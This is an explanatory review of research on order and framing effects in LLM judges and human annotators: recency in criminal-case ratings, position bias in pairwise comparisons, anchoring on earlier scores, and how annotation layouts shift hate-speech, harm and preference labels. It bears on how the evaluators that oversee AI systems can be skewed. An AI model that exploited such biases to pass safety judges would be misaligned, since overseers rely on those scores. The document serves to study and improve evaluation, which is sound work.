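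Most of these error rates fell below 30% when the models could reason freely first. In a stricter answer format, some errors came after a correct calculation. A model might work out that the second person spent more, then answer "less" because the prompt had used that word and the first person did spend less. Scoring only the final word, as Hwang's study did, can't distinguish this kind of slip from a real change of judgment.

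*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine and finance. Mistral 7B answered 88% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they named the right option and 28% when they named a wrong one, though the facts were the same. The gap was much smaller for LLaMA 3.1 70B, which scored 67% and 61%. These questions contained no negation, so misread negation can't explain the difference.

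The yes-or-no version also included negated questions, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" about a person's legal problem. The models answered every wording in a paired set correctly in only 1.0% to 8.3% of cases. These figures make the models look worse than they were, because each set contained dozens of wordings and one mistake was enough to fail. The models also had to answer immediately, and they averaged only 52% to 61% accuracy on individual questions, where guessing would give 50%. Even people may be unsure whether "yes" agrees with the negative statement or contradicts it.

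### Gains and losses

Models also respond to the kind of framing in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions. Describing the same odds as losses instead of gains changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 cases. Most of these changes were between "uncertain" and a firm answer rather than between "yes" and "no".

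Giving models more information may not eliminate the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models look up more facts before choosing, and the gap between their choices under the two wordings shrank for most models. But the gap was ten points or less in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information. All six models answered without extended reasoning, and the paper cites a 2026 study that found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

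## Does order change a model judge's verdict?

Order changes the verdicts of most model judges researchers have tested, but the size of the change, and often its direction, depends on the model and the task. The best comparison with people comes from criminal cases. These cases didn't involve AI, but a judge deciding whether an AI agent deceived its operator would also have to weigh incriminating against exonerating evidence.

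### Evidence of guilt last

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the trials, they also gave a rating after the first of these two parts. The researchers compared 720 final ratings from each model with 715 from an earlier experiment on 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and people without legal training.

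| Who rated | Number of ratings | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Final ratings were always higher when the evidence of guilt came last, which is a recency effect. With a single rating, GPT-4o's effect was about one and a half times as large as people's, and GPT-5.2's was about a quarter as large. Repeating the experiment with much less randomness in the models' answers gave almost the same averages, so random variation doesn't explain the pattern.

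GPT-5.2's single-rating gap of 0.23 is uncertain because each trial used a randomly chosen case, and GPT-5.2 rated some defendants as far more likely to be guilty than others. A slightly different mix of cases could produce a gap that large by itself. But when Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case and combined both rating procedures, GPT-5.2's recency effect was clear (P < .001).

The extra rating affected people and models differently. It made people give more weight to whatever they read last, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. Their final ratings fell by 0.54 points when the evidence of innocence came last and rose by 0.39 when the evidence of guilt came last. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.33 when the evidence of guilt came last and barely changed when the evidence of innocence did.

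Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may anchor on their own first rating. Anchoring could explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose when the evidence of guilt came first, since its first rating was probably high, but it doesn't explain the larger rise when the evidence of innocence came first. Whatever the cause, a judge that scores a transcript in stages may reach a different verdict from one that scores it once at the end.

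The researchers also tried three prompts that might reduce these effects. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another told it to reason carefully, and the third also told it to be ready to justify its rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, or about a fifth, and the other two prompts made no clear difference. For GPT-5.2, the third prompt increased the order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the first two made no clear difference. However, the models had to reply with only a number, so the results don't show what happens when a judge writes out its reasoning first.

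### Are newer models less affected?

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) studied whether it matters if a model gives its judgment while receiving the evidence or only at the end. They found that this timing affected many models differently than it affected people. They also report that position effects are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

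This seems to contradict the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but both findings could be correct. Bessis and colleagues compared two models from one company on one task, so GPT-5.2 could be an exception to a wider trend. The timing of the ratings could also explain the difference. GPT-5.2's order effect was more than twice as large with two ratings as with one, so an experiment that asks for repeated ratings could make the same model look much more biased.

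Whether a model shows recency or primacy may also depend on the type of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items, with the other nine being neutral padding in a fixed order. This is a cleaner test than the criminal cases, where moving the evidence of guilt to the end also moved the evidence of innocence to the start. Four of the model versions showed primacy, changing their stated belief more when the evidence came first.

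Reasoning before answering reduced this primacy effect by about half a deciban in Qwen3 and in a model trained with reinforcement learning, although the estimate for Qwen3 was very uncertain. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so half a deciban would move a belief from 50% to about 53%.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that no training can remove order effects completely. Most language models process text from left to right, so their representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. The paper proves that this design produces primacy, anchoring and dependence on order. It also proves that removing these effects exactly would require computation that grows as fast as the number of possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten pieces of evidence.

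But a proof that an effect must exist doesn't show that it is large enough to matter. The theorems also don't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed recency rather than primacy in the criminal cases.

### How one answer affects the next

When a model judge answers several questions in one conversation, its earlier answers remain in its input. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured the effect of one earlier answer in 22 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The models played survey respondents and answered yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

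Armstrong made two versions of each conversation, inserting "Yes" as the model's first answer in one and "No" in the other, and kept everything else the same, including the question order. Any difference in the second answer therefore had to come from that one word. This differs from the QQ equality, which tests for order effects by comparing pairs of answers in both question orders.

Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, here the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", and calls the difference between the two versions the coupling:

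coupling = log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "No"

Suppose the probability of a second "yes" is 73% after "Yes" and 50% after "No". The log-odds are about 1 and 0, so the coupling is about 1. Probabilities of 99% and 97.3% also give a coupling of about 1. The measure can therefore detect an influence even when the model is almost certain to say "yes" either way and its final verdict would rarely change.

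In 21 of the 22 models, the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

In 15 of the 19 models with chatbot-style training, answering "Yes" to the first question usually made a "yes" to the second less likely. In the three models without that training, it usually made a second "yes" more likely. Some of the decreases are reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 12% of question pairs when the model played a survey respondent, and for 81% when it played a helpful assistant. The meaning of the questions can't explain that difference, because only the instructions changed.

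Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Changing "Yes" to "No" moves this point in a particular direction. Armstrong found that one direction, shared across topics, accounted for most of the effect in each model. Removing it from the model's calculations left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left at least 75%.

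Apparently, each model records that it said "yes" in much the same way whatever the topic, and later processing determines whether this makes another "yes" more or less likely. Removing this shared direction isn't a safe remedy, because even the gentlest method reversed 34% of one Qwen model's answers and 40% of another's when questions were asked on their own.

The models Armstrong tested didn't judge AI outputs, and they answered without extended reasoning. The inserted answers may also have been ones a model would never have given on its own.

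### A comparison with people

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 US adults who had answered a survey about affordable housing. The models answered as residents with a given political party and type of housing. People and models rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a development two miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. Half rated the nearer development first.

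The study tested whether homeowners objected to a nearby development more than renters did. Among people, moving the development closer reduced owners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'. Among the models, Qwen 2.5 14B had the closest gap, at 0.242 points.

Question order changed Qwen's gap by 0.367 points. The published figures imply a gap of about 0.06 when the nearby development came first and about 0.43 when the distant one came first. Neither is close to the human result, but their average is, which made Qwen look accurate. Three other models also showed significant order effects on this measure.

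Among people, question order changed the gap by about 0.04 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that Qwen was more sensitive to order than people were, but Cai and colleagues didn't test that difference directly, and the estimate for people has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The models were also imitating residents, whereas a model judge gives its own verdict, so the size of the effect may be different for a judge.

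### Several scores in one prompt

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to asking one judge about both helpfulness and harm. Six open-weight judges scored each text on several criteria in a single prompt, and the researchers varied the order of the criteria. One dataset contained AI-written summaries of 100 news articles, scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The other contained 96 stories by human writers.

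A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries.

This is direct evidence that the order of questions changes judgments of AI outputs, although none of the criteria concerned harm. It doesn't show whether the change came from the judge's earlier scores or from the criterion's place in the list, or whether asking about helpfulness first would raise or lower a harm score.

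Earlier verdicts on other items can also affect a model's judgment. *AMEL* (2026) tested two small models that reviewed computer code after a conversation containing 50 earlier verdicts, of which 45 were evenly balanced and five were all "no". The five "no" verdicts changed later judgments by about as much when grouped at the start of the conversation as at the end, and spreading them out made little difference, so the effect was neither primacy nor recency. Starting a new conversation for each item would avoid the problem.

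### Which answer comes first

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case in which swapping the order of two answers changes which one the judge prefers. If one answer is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but the swap doesn't reveal which.

In a benchmark that Lech Mazur (2026) launched in April, each judge compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compared them again in the opposite order. The median model switched its preferred version on 45% of the pairs for which it made a clear choice both times. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest rate, at 66%. On average, models picked the version they saw first 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale.

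The similarity of the stories helps explain these rates. A judge that chose at random would flip half the time, so the median model was only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-5.4's rate was well above 50%, which means it often chose by position. A judge can also lower its flip rate by refusing to choose. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 20%, but the benchmark could score only 55% of its pairs.

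Mazur suggests that people are less affected by order, citing Holbrook and colleagues' telephone experiments. But respondents in those experiments gave opinions, so the results can't show how often people would change their choice between two nearly identical stories if the order were reversed.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much smaller effects in some models. It tested 21 judges on pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot questions, and showed them each pair in both orders. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the most capable models generally had the smallest differences.

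Like the acquiescence score, this measure can miss many flips because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by reporting three measures: how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt, how often it keeps its verdict after a swap, and whether its flips favor one position.

Extended reasoning seems to reduce position bias, but not always. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. But GPT-5.4 also reasoned before answering, and it did worst on Mazur's stories.

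The most likely reason is that the stories were almost equally good. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on how much the two answers differ in quality. According to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges shown the same prompt again also change their verdicts most often on close pairs, so some of the flips in Mazur's benchmark are probably random.

The favored position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), judges compared AI-written summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 cases of apparent position bias. It picked the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary in 273 of 329 cases. But when Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to 29 general questions, it usually preferred the first answer on 21 of them.

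*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the models it tested favored the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when quality was lower. An evaluator who measures position bias on one task therefore can't safely use the result to correct scores on another.

### The order of the scores

A judge that scores a single answer still chooses from a list of possible scores. Xu and colleagues rotated this list so that each score from 1 to 5 appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the news summaries.

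| Judge | Picked the first score listed | Picked the last score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias again depended on the model. For most judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine. The larger bias with two options matters for safety evaluations, where the judge often has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". With two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to picking one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%.

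Xu and colleagues also checked whether the order of the scores changed which of four AI outputs ranked first. They compared rankings from one fixed order with rankings averaged over ten rotated orders. The top output changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the effect of position bias, because a single order produces many tied whole-number scores and averaging breaks the ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

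Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores reduced the bias by only 1%, and asking them to check the text step by step reduced it by 8%. Showing them one worked example at each end of the scale reduced it by about a third.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

Prompts differ in whether they ask a judge for its reasons or its verdict first. Cai and colleagues tested both orders with three of their housing models. They compared each model's choices when it gave only an answer with its choices when it also gave a short explanation before or after the answer.

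| Model | Choices that changed with reasons after | Choices that changed with reasons before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation can't influence an answer the model has already written, so the first column roughly measures how often choices changed by chance or because the prompt asked for an explanation at all. Compared with that baseline, writing the reasons first had a large effect on Gemma and Qwen but a modest one on Phi-4.

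Reasons also made Gemma and Qwen less supportive of the developments on average, while Phi-4's changes mostly canceled out. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which format is better, but it does suggest that scores from the two formats aren't interchangeable. If a developer moved the explanation from the end of a judge's reply to the start, a model's safety score might change even if its behavior hadn't.

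### Visible earlier scores

AI systems often revise an output and send it back to a judge, and the prompt may still include the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score causes anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to move toward a number the judge has already seen.

Eight models graded 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Some prompts gave no history, while others described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose the earlier score at random from the scores below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. They collected 185,271 valid ratings.

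| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell significantly for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The increases in pass rates for the last two models were indistinguishable from zero. The effect was weakest for code reviews and stronger for summaries, stories and factual answers, but these differences are uncertain because there were only five texts of each type.

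It isn't clear that the judges were anchoring on the number itself. GPT-4.1's scores for one story fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier one, which looks more like anchoring. The judges may also have inferred that a text with a failing score had something wrong with it, which would be reasonable if the score were genuine, and nobody told them it was random. Either way, the second grade isn't an independent check because it depends on the first.

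A similar effect appeared when GPT-4.1 judged real messages that a company had screened for compliance with its rules. Measured against human labels, an older classifier had mislabeled 222 of 441 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when the prompt didn't include the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 labeled 167 messages correctly on its own, but gave the wrong label for 17 of them when the prompt presented that label as an earlier verdict.

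A warning to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the average loss of accuracy in this second test. But when GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the warning didn't reduce the drop in the summary's score, and asking the model to analyze the summary step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where possible. The only earlier scores they tested were failing ones, so a high earlier score might not raise grades as much as a low one reduced them.

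## How do annotation questions change harm labels and preference data?

Changing the layout of an annotation form can shift the share of texts that people label harmful by several percentage points, even when the texts and definitions stay the same. The best experiments used tweets rather than AI outputs. There is less evidence on preference data, and much of it comes from tasks that have little to do with chatbots.

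### Five layouts for the same two questions

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 US crowdworkers label 3,000 English tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All annotators first read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts and up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three judgments per layout.

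| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

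Asking about each label on its own screen, rather than both on a single screen, raised offensive-language labels by about 7 points and hate-speech labels by about 2. Annotators could tick both labels on the single screen, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the labels side by side may also have made people focus on how they differed. The hate-speech button always came first, which could also have affected the labels, and Kern and colleagues regret not testing the reverse order. They suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

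The order of the two screens mattered much less. Hate-speech labels were 1.4 percentage points less common when the question about offensive language came first, and offensive-language labels were about equally common either way. Kern and colleagues report the hate-speech difference as significant (P < .01). But the difference is only about twice its standard error even if the roughly 18,000 labels are treated as independent, which they aren't, because each annotator supplied about 50.

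In the last two layouts, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the tweets again with the other question. Each label was rarer when its question came second, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. Fatigue is one possible reason, but the design can't separate it from question order. In the two-screen layouts, asking about hate speech immediately beforehand had almost no effect on offensive-language labels, so the 4.6-point drop probably comes from doing a second pass, perhaps because annotators were bored or had already read the tweets.

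Labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts, which the totals don't show. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. But different people labeled the tweets in each layout, and they would have disagreed somewhat even with identical forms. The researchers didn't run any layout twice, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement the layouts caused.

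### Classifiers trained on each set of labels

Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older language model. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on the other 750, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't.

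The classifier trained on single-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy for offensive language when tested on labels from all five layouts together, at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% for the classifier trained on labels from the two-screen layout that asked about hate speech second to 70.4% for the one trained on labels from the two-screen layout that asked about it first.

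These gaps in accuracy are small, but the classifiers' predictions differed more. On offensive language, the four classifiers trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely with one another (alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the single-screen classifier (0.68 to 0.75). A developer who used the single-screen classifier to filter offensive text would therefore block a noticeably different set of tweets than a developer who used one of the other four.

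The classifiers did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, which suggests that they had not learned a distinct standard from each layout. The layout of the test labels still affected the scores, so a developer who collected all the test data with one layout could misjudge how good a classifier was.

### A shortcut in an earlier experiment

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by members of the same team that seems to show a much larger order effect. Kern and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

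| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

They describe the last two rows as opposites, but asking about offensive language first lowered both figures. The slides for a conference talk on the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), suggest why. The 1,007 annotators each labeled 20 tweets, but they didn't always get both questions. When hate speech came first, they got the question about offensive language only if they answered "no". When offensive language came first, they got the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes".

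In the last row, a tweet therefore had to count as offensive before annotators could call it hate speech, yet the table shows more hate speech than offensive language. The 33.8% presumably covers only tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. If so, annotators gave one of the two labels 73% of the time when offensive language came first and 82% of the time when hate speech came first.

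The follow-up questions also created a shortcut, because annotators could finish a tweet immediately by calling it hate speech in one layout or inoffensive in the other. Annotators in a hurry would produce more hate-speech labels in the first layout and fewer hate-speech and offensive-language labels in the second. The table shows this pattern, so the 7.3-point gap in hate-speech labels may reflect the shortcut as well as question order.

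People sometimes give false survey answers to save themselves work, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) warns that annotators may do the same. In one of Beck's experiments, people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when they had to supply the right value themselves. A form that asks "Is this answer harmful?" and follows every "yes" with questions about type and severity could similarly discourage annotators from marking an answer as harmful when it leaves out a liver warning.

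### What annotators read earlier

The 2022 experiment also varied the order of the tweets. Annotators labeled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after reading less hateful ones, but 33% of the time after reading more hateful ones. This contrast effect is much larger than any difference between Kern's layouts. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported scoring texts as less subjective after a run of highly subjective ones. People who have just read several instructions for making weapons might likewise see little wrong with the acetaminophen answer.

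Random ordering prevents consistent runs of this kind, but labels may still drift as people work. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Kern's data and estimated that the fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a hate-speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an offensive-language label.

The drift is less certain than these figures suggest. Everyone who labeled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so if more of the milder tweets happened to fall near the end, the effect would look like fatigue. The statistical tests also treated the 44,550 labels as independent, although they came from only 3,000 tweets.

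Fatigue doesn't fit the details very well either. If annotators were tiring, the second pass through the tweets should show the steepest decline. The estimated decline during that pass was about 6 points for hate speech but less than 1 point for offensive language, compared with about 3 points when annotators labeled offensive language in the first pass. Beck and colleagues still consider fatigue or boredom the most likely cause, because contrast and assimilation don't explain the pattern any better.

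AI answers are often part of a conversation, which makes it harder to randomize their order. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), annotators rated the emotion in people's remarks, either in their original context or in random order. The two sets of ratings differed significantly, and annotators agreed slightly less when they had the context. But context adds information as well as changing the order, so some of the difference may be legitimate. For example, a drug dose that looks safe on its own may be dangerous for a user who mentioned liver disease earlier.

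### Harmful to whom?

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 annotators from five ethnic groups to rate AI-generated images. Each annotator rated about 50 images from a set of 1,000, which were generated from prompts that people had written to expose safety problems in image generators. Annotators saw each image with its prompt and answered two questions on a five-point scale: how harmful or offensive they found the image, and how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it.

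Across all the images they rated, 79% of annotators gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves, 11% did the reverse, and 10% gave equal averages. The differences were mostly modest, and only 24% of annotators rated harm to others more than half a point higher on average.

| Annotators | Harm to self (0–4) | Harm to others (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
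| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The groups' ratings were also closer together when annotators were asked about harm to others instead of harm to themselves. The gap between Black and White annotators shrank from 0.39 points to 0.19, and the gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. Changing the mix of annotators should therefore change the scores more if the form asks about personal reactions than if it asks about harm to others.

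The two questions are about different people, so none of this is a framing effect. Annotators may have had good reasons for their answers. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", one annotator commented, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." The annotator had read the prompt, which someone who came across the image online would not have seen. The phrase "any other people" might also make annotators imagine the most easily offended viewer rather than a typical one.

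The form listed the question about the annotator's own reaction first, so we can't tell from the results whether answering it influenced the second rating. It's also unclear which question gives more consistent ratings. Wang and colleagues write that annotators agreed more about harm to themselves, but the agreement scores they report are higher for harm to others (0.66 versus 0.57).

Safety forms often ask whether an output is harmful without specifying to whom. Some annotators may then report their own reaction while others predict the public's, and the difference in their labels will look like disagreement about the image. Annotators also sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. In their comments, some treated a distorted face as a sign of harm, and some judged the prompt even though they were instructed to prioritize the image.

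### Recalling personal experience first

Questions asked before labeling starts can matter too. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 60 annotators first read a short story about a public dispute and then talked with a chatbot about their own experiences. The software turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could reread while labeling. Another 44 started labeling without these steps. Each person rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

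The annotators who had discussed their experiences rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others (P = .029). They called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the others.

The two groups had different mixes of posts, since 60% of the first group rated the immigration posts but only 45% of the second did. That can't explain the whole difference, because 25 of the 30 individual posts got higher average ratings from the first group. The story, the conversation and the written account were used together, so any of them could have caused the difference. People may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm.

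Munir and colleagues argue against this last explanation because agreement fell instead of rising. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. Both values are close to chance, partly because the researchers deliberately chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. For the posts about gender, the ratings spread out more but their average barely changed, so an annotation team that monitored only the average would have missed the difference.

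Although the posts were synthetic, they imitated social media, so annotators weren't judging an AI system's behavior. Munir and colleagues also call the effect size an upper bound because the posts were unusually ambiguous. The acetaminophen answer is ambiguous in a different way. Someone who had just described a relative's liver disease would be more likely to notice the missing warning, and their higher harm rating would then be better informed.

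### One preference question or two

A form for comparing two AI answers can have one question about overall preference or separate questions about helpfulness and harm. Suppose one answer about acetaminophen gives exact doses but no liver warning, while another gives the warning but no doses. If 90% of annotators find the first more helpful and 80% find the second safer, the reward-model formula scores the first answer 2.2 higher on helpfulness and 1.4 lower on safety.

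If a developer gives the two scores equal weight, the first answer leads by 0.8, equivalent to 69% of annotators preferring it. Doubling the weight on safety puts it 0.6 behind, equivalent to 36% preferring it. The developer has to choose the weight openly when the questions are separate, but a single question leaves the choice to each annotator, and its wording can influence that choice without anyone noticing.

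*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmfulness judgments in separate conversations. Workers asking a model for help picked the more helpful of two responses, while workers trying to make it misbehave picked the more harmful one.

In *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) combined a general preference question about responses from DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow with questions about whether a response broke a particular rule. One of the 23 rules prohibited medical advice but allowed answers to general questions about medicine. A rater applying this rule might fail the acetaminophen answer for recommending a dose, whether or not it included the warning.

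In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on about 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the form of the question changes preference data for AI outputs. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better, though. With separate questions, annotators don't have to decide how much weight to give safety against helpfulness. This removes one source of disagreement by leaving that decision to the developer. Annotators also checked for harm before ranking helpfulness, which might have made them less forgiving of useful but risky answers.

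### Picking the better answer or the worse one

Anthropic's workers picked the better response in one task and the worse response in the other. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing Versus Rejecting*, argued that people can judge the same two options differently when asked which to reject rather than which to choose, even though rejecting one means keeping the other. Participants read about a custody dispute between two parents. One was average in every respect, while the other had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as frequent work travel.

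In Shafir's custody experiment, 64% of people chose the parent with strong advantages and strong drawbacks when asked who should get custody, and 55% chose the same parent when asked who should be denied it. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for advantages when choosing and for drawbacks when rejecting. By that logic, annotators could pick an answer with exact doses and no liver warning over a bland one both when asked which answer is better and when asked which is worse.

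Larger replications didn't support this. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the custody problem with 7,901 people, and the two figures were 45.5% and 47.6%. They add up to 93%, so the small effect ran in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and Compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed an effect like the original, two showed the opposite, and four showed none.

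Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for another idea, that people distinguish between options more sharply when choosing than when rejecting. If 70% of annotators picked answer A as the better one, but only 60% picked answer B as the worse one, the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.8 from the first question and 0.4 from the second. Both would favor A, but mixing the two kinds of data would make some preferences look weaker than they are. These experiments used short descriptions of people and products, so it is uncertain whether the same happens with AI answers.

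### What "better" refers to

Even "Which is better?" can mean several things. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied two of these meanings in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by asking people to compare short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. Paths can be compared by the points they earn or by regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A vehicle that starts beside its destination and takes a detour might earn more points than one that starts far away and drives perfectly, but it would also have more regret.

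A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about which kind of comparison people are making, and it can learn the wrong goal if that assumption is incorrect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices match the assumption: showing them the relevant quantities, training them to use one kind of comparison, and changing only the question to encourage one kind. All three had significant effects.

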